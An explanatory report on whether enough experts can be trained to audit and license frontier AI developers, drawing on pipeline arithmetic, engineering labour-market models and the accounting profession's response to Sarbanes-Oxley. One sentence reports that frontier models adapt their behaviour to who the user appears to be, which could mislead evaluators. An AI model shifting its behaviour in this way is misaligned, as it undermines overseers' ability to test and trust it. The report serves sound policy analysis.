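# Training enough experts to audit and license advanced AI

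## What AI audits and licences require of people

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI developer's systems or practices against the developer's own claims, a standard or a law. It is part of AI assurance, the wider work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, much of which developers do in-house. Most audit proposals concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models or ones close to them. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to order yearly audits of these developers, starting in 2028. Legislators, advocates and the industry itself now call for outside assessment, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). Some people would go further and create a licensing regime, under which a developer or model needs a regulator's permission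 before development or release. All of this work needs people, so a law that requires an assessment of every frontier model raises the questions of who will do the assessing and when there will be enough of them.

James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, wrote in The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) that Illinois has no licence, certification or registry for AI auditors, and so its law describes "a profession that does not exist". Their company would profit from such a profession, but NetChoice (2026), a trade association that wanted the audit requirement struck out, reported the same gap to the Illinois legislature and concluded that developers could not comply by 2028. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied in *Show Your Work* that a 2028 start leaves everyone enough time to prepare. Whether it does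 depends on how long an auditor takes to train, which NetChoice did not estimate.

The gap extends beyond Illinois. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework for governing frontier AI that OpenAI had proposed to policymakers. It found that OpenAI had developed the parts on pre-emption (federal law overriding state law) far more fully than the assessor institutions on which the rest of the framework depends.

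### Licences, credentials and accreditation

People use the word "licence" in this debate for permissions that bind different parties, and each permission calls for different staff.

Strictly speaking, an AI licence covers a developer or a model. The campaign group ControlAI proposes three tiers of licence, beginning with one for training any model that takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer). An applicant would have to present a detailed plan for reducing risks, and the regulator would need people who can tell a good plan from a bad one before training starts. A shortage of assessors would therefore do more harm than it would under an audit law. A model can stay in use while its audit is late, but a late licence decision keeps it off the market and puts the regulator under pressure to approve the model without proper scrutiny.

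The United States already has something close to a licensing regime, though on paper it is voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, developers can give the government up to thirty days of access to a model before release. Sen's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* compares the order's components to those of a licensing regime and notes that within weeks the government had used it to shape the release terms of two very powerful models. The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement de facto licensing.

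A disclosure statement can look like a licence but needs hardly any experts to process. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar a large frontier developer from operating a frontier model without a current statement on file, but the statement would contain names, addresses, owners and points of contact, which a clerk can process.

A credential is a qualification that an individual assessor holds, either by choice or because a law requires it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes two routes. Professional certification lets people build expertise in a subject. In professional registration, an industry authority assesses people's existing skills and experience against professional standards, as in law and dentistry. American legislation has so far been less demanding. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial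 Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "demonstrated competence" but no particular credential. The California State Assembly's *AB 1405*, a bill that would have AI auditors file their details, would let them choose which qualifications to list.

Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is competent to carry out assessments. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, grants it. The FRONTIER Act would create something very similar, called a licence. A private body would need a licence from the Department of Commerce to act as an independent verification organisation (IVO), which would audit AI developers under public rules. Only the assessor would hold a licence, not the developer or the model.

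An applicant for that licence would have to set out the technical qualifications of the staff and subcontractors it meant to use, so licensing an organisation would also involve assessing individuals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes tiered certificates for individuals and accreditation for organisations based on their certified staff and quality management. The number of accredited organisations can still overstate the number of available experts, because the FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment, and the same few specialists could appear in several applications.

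### The experts an audit draws on

Brundage and colleagues say an audit needs at least deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and they add specialists for particular hazards. Together these cover at least five occupations.

Machine-learning evaluators design and run tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, which is closer to research than to inspection. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko gives the example of the non-profit laboratory Transluce, which found in August 2026 that frontier models adapt their behaviour to who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who did not know about them could misread a test.

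Information security specialists check whether an outsider could steal or tamper with a model. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, already do much of this work, so audits can draw on an established profession. Biologists, chemists and nuclear specialists judge whether a model's output would really help someone build a weapon, a judgement few machine-learning researchers can make.

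Audit method is a skill of its own. An auditor has to decide what evidence would settle a claim, gather it, record it so that somebody else could repeat the work, and sign a conclusion. The Malackowskis think that the large accounting firms have this skill but lack a way to combine it with expertise in frontier models. In their view, the specialised evaluation laboratories have the technical depth but test models rather than attest to compliance, and many have research ties with the companies they would examine. Audits also need people trained in law and governance to read the statute and the company's safety policies, interview staff, and work out who in the company decided what. The UK government and the Alan Turing Institute studied the skills of AI auditors and found that governance roles rely more on leadership and strategy and technical roles on knowledge of complex systems, while every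 audit role requires an understanding of risks and regulation.

The expertise an audit needs depends on what it covers. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* separates evaluations of the finished system from audits of its training design, deployment and security. An audit of training design covers the training data and computing power. It probably needs someone who has trained large models, and most of those people work for the developers.

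Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team must have every role the development team has, because it can't audit a role it lacks. That seems too strict for some audits. An auditor doesn't need to be able to build a model to confirm that the company ran the tests it promised. The standard is more persuasive when the auditor must judge whether the tests were good enough. The FRONTIER Act includes both tasks. Large developers are audited yearly on whether they have complied with their own safety frameworks, and for the very largest, an IVO also continually assesses whether the framework is adequate. Judging adequacy will require far more of the scarce specialists.

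A single headcount of "AI auditors" therefore overstates how much auditing they can do. Suppose a country has 200 auditors, 15 of whom are biosecurity specialists, and every audit needs one biosecurity specialist full time. The country can then run only 15 audits at once, even if it hires another hundred machine-learning evaluators.

### The stages of a training pipeline

A training pipeline begins with entry, when people decide to join an occupation and find a place to train. Completion is the share of entrants who finish their training. During supervised practice, which may overlap with coursework or follow it, the trainee does real work while a qualified person is responsible for the result. Authorisation comes when an examiner, employer or regulator lets the trainee work alone. Retention is the share of authorised people who stay in the occupation from one year to the next. The training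 lag is the time from a person's decision to enter the occupation to their authorisation.

For AI auditors, most of this is informal. The UK government found that British assurance firms train their auditors in-house because relevant courses are expensive and few have much practical use. Brundage and colleagues also expect auditors to learn much of what they need on the job. They would let people without accreditation take limited roles in audits, such as technical analysis, which amounts to a supervised-practice stage. They suggest recruiting from universities, where graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors already have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income. These recruits would need only supplementary training, so they should be ready sooner than beginners.

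Formal authorisation of auditors hardly exists. Both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act require a lead auditor to sign the compliance audit, but neither specifies a credential for that person. On paper, this shortens the training lag, because anyone a developer can defend as competent may start immediately. It also means that a government can always end a shortage of auditors by lowering the standard for who counts as one. Brundage and colleagues worry about this. They argue that demand should help the market grow, but that asking for the impossible encourages auditors to cut corners.

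Retaining experts does not guarantee that their skills stay useful, because advances in technology can make those skills obsolete. Similarly, under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would lose its licence if such advances made its methods obsolete.

A labour-market signal is anything from which people or training providers can learn that demand has changed, such as pay, vacancies, a new law or a public incident. Signals affect the stages at different speeds. A pay rise can keep an experienced auditor from leaving this month, but a student attracted by the same rise cannot help meet demand until the training lag has passed, and demand may be quite different by then.

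### How fast a pool of experts can grow

The arithmetic of the pool is simple. Next period's experts are the present experts who stay, plus the trainees who finish, plus the lateral entrants, who arrive already skilled from the same or an adjacent occupation:

$$E_{\text{next}} = E_{\text{stay}} + T_{\text{finish}} + L$$

The number of experts can grow only as fast as the supervision limit allows, which is the number of trainees that one qualified expert can train at a time. If each pair of experts can take on one trainee, then 200 experts can train 100 people at a time, however many apply. Because the number of training places depends on the number of experts, a small occupation grows slowly in absolute numbers even when money and applicants are plentiful. Higher pay for beginners does not speed up this growth once every training place is filled.

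A hypothetical occupation has 200 experts and one trainee for every two experts. Training takes two years, 80% of trainees complete it, and 10% of experts leave each year. Each new cohort starts when the previous one finishes.

After one year nobody has finished training and 180 experts remain. After two years 162 of the original experts remain, 80 of the 100 trainees join them, and the pool stands at 242. That is growth of 21% in two years, or 10% a year, and at such a pace doubling takes about seven years. (Since finishers arrive only every second year, the actual count first passes 400 in year eight.) With no lateral entrants and every training place full, the general rule is

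$$E_{t+n} = E_t\,[(1-q)^n + s\,c]$$

where *n* is the length of training in years, *q* the share of experts who leave each year, *s* the number of trainees per expert and *c* the completion rate. Small changes in these inputs move the doubling time a great deal.

| Change to the hypothetical case | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| Training takes one year | 2.6 years |
| Training takes four years | 51 years |
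| One trainee for every expert | 3 years |
| 60% of trainees complete | 13 years |
| 20% of experts leave each year | 35 years |

The pool of experts stops growing once about 22.5% of them leave each year. The base case is optimistic because it assumes that new experts supervise trainees from their first day. If they must wait two years, the pool in year four is 261 instead of 293. Teaching also takes time away from auditing. If each trainee takes up a fifth of one expert's working week, 100 trainees would take up the full working time of 20 experts in the years when a new law has raised demand.

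Lateral entry has the largest effect on the size of the pool. With 50 lateral entrants a year added to the base case, the pool more than doubles by year four, going from 200 to 230, 337, 353 and then 503. That is 210 more experts than in the base case that year, of whom 172 are lateral entrants who have stayed and 38 are people whom the larger pool had the capacity to train.

The obvious source of lateral entrants to frontier AI auditing is the developers, but their former staff often hold shares in the companies an auditor would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding equity directly in the company under audit, and suggest that people who have recently left a frontier developer could work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks. Such rules protect independence but reduce the number of lateral entrants, especially senior people who could supervise others.

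The timing of a law matters as much as the rates. Suppose a government allows eighteen months between the signing of an audit law and the first audits, roughly the interval in Illinois. If training takes two years, nobody who enters the field in response to the law will be ready when audits begin. In the hypothetical case without lateral entrants, the pool would have shrunk to about 171 by then. The FRONTIER Act seems to address part of this problem, since the deadline for a very large developer to hire an IVO would fall a year after the government first licenses one with the capacity to take on work. But the bill's yearly compliance audits would begin a year after enactment, whether or not auditors exist.

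The equation counts people but not how many audits they can complete. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever they can, which would let each expert do more audits. They add that rising stakes may require deeper audits, which would offset the time saved.

Data from older occupations can replace the made-up inputs. American engineering provides the supply elasticity, the percentage change in the number of workers or entrants that follows a one per cent change in pay. American accounting shows how entry responds when audit work surges and when qualifying for a licence takes longer. Bank examiners and drug reviewers provide training times and leaving rates inside a regulator. Europe's medical device assessors show the delays that follow when new rules arrive before there are people to apply them. Data protection officers and defence cybersecurity assessors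 are the best guide to how far people moving from other jobs can fill an occupation that a law has created. For AI itself, the missing figures are how many people can do the work now, what they earn, and how many audits the new laws will require.

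## Engineers in the United States: how enrolment follows pay

Economists have studied American engineers since the 1950s, when employers complained that they could not hire enough of them. An engineering degree takes four to five years and usually leads straight into work, so economists can fairly easily compare the pay students saw when they enrolled with the pay they found when they graduated. *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market* (Syverson, 1988) reports that the number of first-year students fell from 79,872 in 1965 to 51,925 in 1973, then rose to 115,303 in 1982. The size of the generation does not explain the fall, because nearly all the students were men and the number of eighteen-year-old men kept growing while enrolment fell.

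Pay and job prospects explain enrolment much better, but economists disagree about whether students choose based on current pay or on the careers they expect to have. This matters for any new profession, because students who consider only current pay can graduate in large numbers after the need has passed.

### How a shortage can outlast rising pay

In a simple market, employers who cannot fill posts raise pay until enough people take up the work. American engineering after the war did not seem to fit this pattern. Blank and Stigler (1957), in *The Supply of Engineers*, found that the profession had grown very fast even while engineers' pay fell relative to that of the working population. Kuehn and Salzman recount that economists of the period saw little sign of a classic shortage in wages, employment or graduate numbers.

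Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, attributed the vacancies that employers reported to a dynamic shortage, in which demand for engineers rises every year and pay follows without catching up. Employers take time to notice that the pay they offer no longer fills their posts, and more time to raise it. By then, the pay needed to fill them has risen again.

Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, had already worked out the mathematics for many linked occupations. For a single occupation it reduces to one equation:

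$$\frac{dX}{dt} = g - m\,r\,X$$

Here *X* is the number of unfilled posts and *g* is the number of posts that growing demand adds each year. Each extra $1,000 of pay reduces the shortage by *m* posts, partly by attracting engineers and partly by leading employers to seek fewer of them. Employers raise pay by *r* thousand dollars a year for each unfilled post. The shortage grows until it levels off at *g*/(*mr*), and pay ends up rising by *g*/*m* thousand dollars a year.

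Suppose demand adds 1,000 posts a year, each $1,000 increase in pay cuts the shortage by 500 posts, and employers raise pay by $1,000 a year for every 1,000 posts they cannot fill. The market settles at 2,000 unfilled posts, with pay rising by $2,000 a year for as long as demand keeps growing. If employers instead raised pay by $2,000 a year for every 1,000 unfilled posts, the shortage would settle at 1,000 posts, and pay would still rise by $2,000 a year.

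In Arrow's equations, people respond to pay at once, so the whole shortage comes from employers' delay in raising pay and none of it from training time. In practice, engineers also need years of study, and students need time to notice that pay has changed. According to Syverson's summary, Arrow and Capron regarded dynamic shortages as a normal part of adjusting to higher demand, not a sign of trouble. Vacancies are therefore weak evidence that a country trains too few people. Employers that cannot raise pay quickly, which often include public agencies, may have many vacancies even when plenty of people could do the work.

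Arrow also showed that when people can move between occupations, rising demand in some occupations raises pay in all of them, including those where demand has not changed. AI audit firms and developers recruit from the same machine-learning researchers, so the cost of an auditor can rise without any new audit work.

### Freeman's cobweb model

In the model that the economist Richard Freeman published in *A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers* (1976), students choose engineering because of what engineers earn at the time, but training takes years, so they graduate into a market that their own numbers have changed. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) gives the founding of NASA in 1958 as an example of a shock that could start such a cycle. Demand for engineers jumps, but hardly any new ones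 can graduate for about four years, so pay jumps too. The high pay attracts too many students. When they graduate, pay falls, enrolment falls with it, and four years later engineers are scarce again. The model gets its name from the cobweb shape that this cycle traces around the balance point on a supply-and-demand diagram.

The derivation is short. Suppose this year's graduating class is *n* people larger than the number that would keep the market in balance (*n* is negative if the class is too small). Pay falls by δ for each surplus graduate, or δ*n* in all. Entry falls by β for each dollar that pay falls, so βδ*n* fewer people enrol. They would have graduated *k* years later, which gives

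$$n_{t+k} = -\beta\delta\, n_t$$

If, for example, $1,000 of extra pay attracts 300 more entrants and a shortfall of 1,000 graduates raises pay by $2,000, then βδ is 0.6. With a four-year degree, a class that is 1,000 too small leads to one that is 600 too large after four years, one that is 360 too small after eight, and one that is 216 too large after twelve.

The swings die out if βδ is below 1, repeat forever if it is exactly 1, and grow if it is above 1. At 0.9 they die out very slowly, and the class is still 590 away from balance after twenty years. The length of training affects only the timing. If engineers took one year to train, the market would go from 1,000 too few to 360 too few in two years instead of eight. An occupation with short training can therefore have the same gluts as engineering, but they end sooner.

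Freeman's study of the American market for engineers covers 1948 to 1972. In his model, as Syverson describes it, first-year enrolment depends on engineers' starting pay, pay in other professions and enrolment in earlier years. Starting pay depends on research and development spending, the output of durable goods and the size of the latest graduating class. The model therefore implies that a large graduating class reduces enrolment the following year, and Freeman found that it did.

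Syverson re-estimated the 1976 model with very similar results and then extended it to 1984. The extended model predicted first-year enrolment of 103,059 for 1985, against an actual 103,225, and 96,067 for 1986, against an actual 99,238. These are good forecasts, but the model includes previous years' enrolment, which already predicts much of the result. Syverson also tried to reproduce an earlier version of Freeman's model, but the fit was worse and few of the estimates were statistically significant.

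Syverson also found that research and development spending alone accounted for 94% of the variation in engineers' starting pay between 1948 and 1972. The federal government paid for about half of that spending, so its budgets helped cause the shortages and gluts of engineers. Audit laws would likewise make a government the main source of demand for AI auditors, and a change of policy could leave trainees without work.

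A later review, *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor* (Freeman, 1982), put the supply elasticity for particular professions at about 2 to 3, compared with 1 to 2 for college entry as a whole. A 10% pay rise would increase supply to a profession by 20 to 30%. In percentage terms, βδ is the elasticity of entry multiplied by the percentage fall in pay that follows a 1% rise in supply. If the elasticity is 2.5, the swings die out only if a 1% rise in graduates lowers pay by less than 0.4%.

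Long training does not always produce a glut. Syverson points out that demand may keep growing fast enough to absorb each larger class. Pashigian's 1977 study of American lawyers, which Syverson reviews, found slow adjustment without cobweb swings. Part of the reason seems to be that law schools added places slowly. Limits on training places can prevent a glut, but they also prolong shortages.

### Students who look ahead

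Anyone who reads the enrolment figures can predict a cobweb glut about four years in advance. If enough students did this, they would choose less crowded fields and the cycle would largely disappear.

Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, built a model in which students partly behave this way. They choose engineering for the value of the whole career, which in simplified form is

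$$V_t = \sum_{i=k+1}^{T} \frac{w^{e}_{t+i}}{(1+\rho)^{i}}$$

where *V* is the present value of the engineering pay, *w*<sup>e</sup>, that a student expects to earn between graduation and retirement in year *T*, and ρ is the annual rate at which students discount later income.

The two models differ most when a pay rise is temporary. Suppose engineers start earning $10,000 more a year and a degree takes four years. If the rise lasts for a forty-year career, it is worth about $141,000 to a new student at a discount rate of 5%. If it ends one year after graduation, it is worth about $7,800. Students in Freeman's model would respond equally to both, while students in the other model, who look ahead with full knowledge, would almost ignore the temporary rise.

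The rest of the model connects students' choices to the job market. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes an earlier version, in which pay depends on the number of working engineers and on shifts in demand. Entry depends on expected career earnings, the appeal of other professions and the previous year's entry. The number of engineers is last year's number, minus those who leave, plus new arrivals. Ryoo and Rosen used data from a government household survey, the Engineering Manpower Commission and the National Science Foundation. They tried versions in which students consider current pay, past pay, future pay, or both past and future pay, and concluded that students look forward. Fewer people enrol when engineering schools are full, because they expect a crowded job market when they graduate.

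Both papers find that enrolment responds strongly to pay, and Ryoo and Rosen call it "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects. The papers disagree about whether students anticipate gluts. In Freeman's model, today's shortage causes the next glut, and students fail to see it coming. If Ryoo and Rosen are right, students avoid much of the glut they can foresee, and the worst gluts come from unexpected events, such as a sudden cut in research spending.

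Ryoo and Rosen conclude that subsidies to train people ahead of demand are misplaced unless policymakers know more about the future market than the people in it. Before it publishes its plans, a legislature preparing an audit law may be one of the few that do. Announcing a believable start date early would give students and employers that knowledge, and would cost much less than a subsidy.

At the National Academies workshop where Rosen and Ryoo presented their model, participants doubted that it would work as well for people with doctorates. Doctoral training takes longer, so students need to know when demand will rise or fall, but such changes appear in the data only years later. Students may also overrate their chances of success. Another concern at the workshop was that employers facing a shortage may hire less qualified people, which fills the posts but can lead to more errors.

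The model also left out immigration. According to the National Academy of Engineering, employers have been able to add engineers within about a year since the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, which makes the cycles faster and the changes in pay smaller. In *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists*, Bound, Braga and colleagues simulated a market in which American firms could hire no more foreign computer scientists than they could in 1994. By 2004, wages would have been 2.8 to 3.8% higher and 7.0 to 13.6% more Americans would have worked in the occupation. Recruits from abroad fill posts quickly, but they also hold down the pay rises that would attract new trainees. People who move in from other occupations probably have the same effect.

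Later research suggests that students consider both their expected earnings and the current job market when they choose a subject. *Forecasting Against a Published Ceiling* (2026) cites an experiment by Wiswall and Zafar in which students revised their choice of subject when their expected earnings changed. It also cites Blom, Cadena and Keys, who found that during recessions students move towards fields with lower unemployment.

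### Petroleum engineering from boom to bust

Petroleum engineering is a useful test because pay and enrolment both changed a lot. *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* (Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn, 2018) describes how the boom began. Oil companies had hired many engineers in the 1970s and early 1980s but few afterwards, so by the early 2000s much of the workforce was nearing retirement. Then oil prices rose steeply and companies explored more.

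| Year | Average starting pay (2014 dollars) | Bachelor's degrees awarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 65,024 | – |
| 2003 | 73,029 | 252 |
| 2008 | 73,711 | 521 |
| 2009 | 91,275 | – |
| 2011 | – | 1,030 |
| 2013 | 99,111 | – |
| 2017 | – | 2,550 |

The 2017 degree count comes from a survey by Lloyd Heinze of Texas Tech University, which the industry magazine JPT reported. The other figures come from Lynn and colleagues. Petroleum engineers' pay also rose relative to that of other engineers. New petroleum engineers earned 2% more than new chemical engineers in 1997 and 32% more in 2010.

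Starting pay peaked in 2013 and degrees peaked four years later, in 2017, which fits the cobweb model. The start of the boom fits less well. Degrees doubled between 2008 and 2011, but most of those graduates would have entered university between about 2004 and 2007, before starting pay jumped 24% in 2009. Some had transferred from other subjects in their second or third year. Others may have responded to the expected retirements or the rising oil price, as students who look ahead would.

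Lynn and colleagues calculate two supply elasticities for petroleum engineers from 2003 to 2013. In a household survey, employment grew by 58% and pay by just under 25%, which implies an elasticity of 2.4. In an employer survey, employment grew by 200% and pay by over 35%, which implies 5.7. The elasticities differ mainly because the surveys' estimates of the number of petroleum engineers in 2003 differ. Lynn and colleagues warn against relying on either figure, partly because supply can respond more over ten years than over one or two, and partly because a small occupation can grow quickly in percentage terms. The lower figure is within Freeman's range of 2 to 3, though.

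Much of the growth came from young people. The most common age of a petroleum engineer fell from just under fifty in 2003 to under thirty in 2013. Lynn and colleagues questioned the heads of thirteen leading departments. The four who replied said they had no difficulty recruiting students but some trouble finding teachers, so departments hired more people from industry. A new profession has few such veterans, so it would be harder to increase the number of trainees it can supervise.

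Official forecasts did not help students much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics predicted falling employment for petroleum engineers until its 2008 edition. It later predicted growth of 26% between 2012 and 2022, shortly before the market collapsed. In 2013, a current and a former head of the petroleum engineering department at Texas A&M University gave a better warning. They pointed out that first-year enrolment nationwide had risen by 55% in a year, from 1,388 to 2,153. They feared that the job market would not keep up, but enrolment continued to rise.

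Oil prices fell sharply in 2014. Only two-thirds of the class of 2015 found jobs in oil and gas, compared with 95% of the class of 2014. By late 2016 the industry had cut more than 300,000 jobs, JPT reported. Enrolment in American petroleum programmes fell only slightly at first, from 11,474 in autumn 2014 to 11,069 a year later, but was down to 6,263 by autumn 2017, according to JPT. Students who had already spent years on the degree were slower to leave than beginners, so universities awarded a record number of degrees three years after the price fell.

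Universities were also slow to adjust. Mississippi State University closed its petroleum programme in 1995 and reopened it in 2014. It expected 25 students in autumn 2015 and got 67, just as the jobs were disappearing.

Enrolment then fell too far. Heinze's final survey, described in JPT's *More Students Going Into Petroleum Engineering Programs*, counted only 660 students about to graduate, and employers were competing for them. Business Insider (2023) reported that undergraduate numbers were 75% below their 2014 level even though the average petroleum graduate earned 40% more than a computer science graduate. JPT noted that enrolment had kept falling after oil passed $90 a barrel. First- and second-year numbers eventually rose by 13%. Heinze thought this was probably because students saw the classes above them getting jobs and internships.

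Students returned later than current pay alone would predict, perhaps because they expected oil work to shrink over the long run or remembered the layoffs. In 2015, a Penn State department head told The Maritime Executive (*U.S. Students Lose Enthusiasm for Petroleum Degrees*) that the previous slump in the degree's popularity had lasted twenty years. Training capacity also shrank, as the number of American campuses offering the degree fell from 35 to 20. A government that ordered AI audits and then postponed or repealed them could lose recruits in the same way, and restoring the law alone might not bring them back.

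### A hot field or a long pipeline

The supply of petroleum engineers took years to respond because students needed a specialised degree. David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought most AI work was different. He said employers always scramble for talent in a hot new field, but most AI tools do not take years to learn. He contrasted this with a shortage of surgeons or nuclear engineers, where there is "a five- to 10-year pipeline between demand and supply".

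Autor made the remark to a news outlet, which repeated it in a report on a study by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The news report dates from the Biden administration, so he made the remark no later than January 2025. CSET had found little evidence of a large and urgent gap in AI skills, and thought any shortage was probably limited to a few highly specialised roles, such as research scientists.

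More recent figures partly support Autor. Bachelor's degrees in computing rose by 11.9% in 2024–25 to a record 45,932, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates. Supply caught up, but those graduates had enrolled four to five years earlier, so they took as long to train as engineers do. The quick response Autor describes depends on people who already have a technical education and need only learn new tools.

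Meanwhile, the number of new computer science students fell in 2025 by 12.9% at bachelor's level, 10.3% at master's level and 15.0% at doctoral level, according to the same Computing Research Association survey. *Fewer students choose computer science*, in the Independent on Saturday, reports that computer science enrolment at four-year colleges fell by 8.1% that autumn, the largest one-year drop for any major since at least 2020. The National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment data from nearly all American universities, found that the decline continued into spring 2026 while undergraduate enrolment as a whole grew.

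Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster* attributes the decline in computer science enrolment to students' expectation that AI coding tools will leave them with fewer jobs. In *Computer Science Majors Decline, Consistent with Nationwide Trends* (Opperman, 2025), the head of Princeton's computer science department says this perception "doesn't quite match reality". Smaller classes will suit the job market if it shrinks as students expect, but if it doesn't, employers could face a shortage from about 2029, when those who enrolled in 2025 graduate.

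The fall in computer science enrolment overstates the loss of people with relevant skills, because some students have chosen neighbouring subjects. Data science and data analytics together had more than 35,000 students in autumn 2025, up from a few hundred when they became separate categories in 2020, according to Slashdot's *Fewer US College Students Major in CS. More Choose Data Science, Engineering*. Universities do not always have room for everyone who wants to study AI. One University of California department limited the first intakes to its new AI degree to protect quality, TechSpot reported. The Computing Research Association thinks visa and immigration problems probably explain part of the fall in total graduate enrolment.

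AI audits need people on both sides of Autor's distinction. An experienced penetration tester may learn to test AI systems fairly quickly, but a research-level evaluator or a biosecurity specialist often has a doctorate. Most doctoral students who began in autumn 2025 will finish in 2030 or later, so the 15% drop in new computer science doctoral students will have little effect on the first Illinois audits in 2028. It could, however, leave a licensing regime short of evaluators in the early 2030s.

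## Accountants in the United States: a surge in audit work and a longer licence

Anyone who signs the audit of an American public company's accounts needs a licence as a certified public accountant (CPA) as well as a degree, whereas an engineer can usually start work with a degree alone. Accounting therefore shows how the supply of auditors responds when governments change the amount of audit work or the qualifications for doing it. It is also the most frequently cited model for AI audit, and some proposals would copy its regulator too. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made audits much longer within about two years. A separate rule, which states began to enforce in 1983, added a fifth year of study to the licence requirements.

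### Six years to a licence

State boards of accountancy issue the licences. A candidate studies accounting at university, passes a national exam in four sections and works in the profession for a year or two. The boards' national association and the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the main professional body, recommend a model law to states. *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility* (Liger-Burton, 2025) sets out the three routes to a licence in that law.

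| Route | Years of study | Years of experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree plus 30 credit hours | about 5 | 1 | about 6 |
| Graduate degree in accounting | 5 or more | 1 | 6 or more |
| Bachelor's degree only | 4 | 2 | 6 |

These totals assume that candidates pass the exam while they study or work. The bachelor's-only route, which most states added in 2025 and 2026, replaces a year of tuition with a year of paid work, so it does not shorten the training lag. Some students are faster. Alexa Keating, interviewed in CFO Dive's *Tracking CPA licensure paths* (2025), earned five years' worth of credits in four.

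Candidates are useful to their employers well before they qualify. Steven Zuniga, another student in the CFO Dive interviews, finished his studies in May 2026, was due to join Deloitte in July and expected his licence in late 2027. An accounting firm can staff much of an audit with candidates like him, as long as a CPA takes responsibility for the result.

Many CPAs leave audit firms. Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, compiled the careers of 17,592 CPAs from their online résumés. About 55% had left public accounting, the part of the profession that serves outside clients, for other jobs after an average of seven years.

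### Sarbanes-Oxley and the scramble for auditors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms and set their standards. Section 404 also gave auditors a large new task. A company's managers must assess its internal controls, the checks that prevent or catch errors and fraud in its accounts, and an outside auditor must report on that assessment.

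According to PCAOB testimony, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, issued its rules for managers in June 2003, and the PCAOB issued the auditing standard in March 2004. Larger companies had to comply for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004. Auditors therefore had about 28 months' notice of the law but only eight months' notice of what the work would involve, and neither period was long enough to train a CPA from the beginning.

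Firms looked for people who were already trained. External audits were taking up to 60% longer, according to *CPA Recruitment Intensifies*, an article from the period. Grant Thornton, one of the larger firms outside the Big Four that dominate the market, had hundreds of job openings. The head of human resources at its competitor BDO Seidman said the firm would hire everyone it could find with enough experience for Section 404 work.

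The largest firms also gave up clients. Mendoza College's *New tax laws have accounting firms booming* (2005) reports that by February 2005 they were so busy that they were referring work to smaller firms. Nationally, small and mid-sized firms' share of public company audits rose from 22% in 2002 to 30% in 2004, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2006) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. Large firms cited lack of capacity, risk and low profits as reasons for dropping clients. GAO concluded that smaller companies could still find auditors, but the firms that took them on seemed to be getting more of the risky clients.

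The profession coped partly because it was big enough to redistribute its work. Large firms kept the most important clients, which accounted for 98% of public companies' revenue, and passed others to smaller firms with spare capacity. Frontier AI auditors would have much less room to do this, because there are few developers to audit and all of them are important.

The act also increased demand for accountants other than the auditors. To protect auditors' independence, it barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audited. When GAO surveyed smaller companies that had complied with Section 404, 128 of the 158 that replied had hired a separate accounting firm or consultant to help them prepare. AI audits could similarly create work for specialists other than the auditors if developers hire outside help to get ready.

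### What the rush cost

Audit fees rose considerably, partly because of Section 404 and partly because auditors faced a new regulator, stricter record-keeping and greater legal risk. Companies do not report separately what they pay for the internal-control audit, so GAO compared small companies that had complied by 2004 with those that had not. Among companies with a market value of $75 million or less, those that had complied paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, about 44% more than the $0.79 paid by the others. But only 66 small companies had complied, and some had volunteered, so they may have been unusual.

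Data from much later suggest a smaller difference. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) follows a sample of 96 companies between 2019 and 2023. In the year a company lost its exemption from the internal-control audit, its audit fees rose by a median of 13%, or $219,000. The two samples are small and cover different companies, but part of the early cost probably came from doing unfamiliar work in a hurry.

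Regulators made the work harder than necessary. Companies and auditors told GAO that much of the guidance arrived during the first year of audits instead of before it. In May 2005 the PCAOB advised auditors to use their judgement and fit the audit to the client's risks rather than work through standard checklists. In 2007 it replaced the auditing standard and dropped procedures it considered unnecessary. A regulator can relieve a shortage of auditors without training anyone, by working out which parts of an audit are worth doing. Finding this out in a trial before audits become compulsory would be cheaper.

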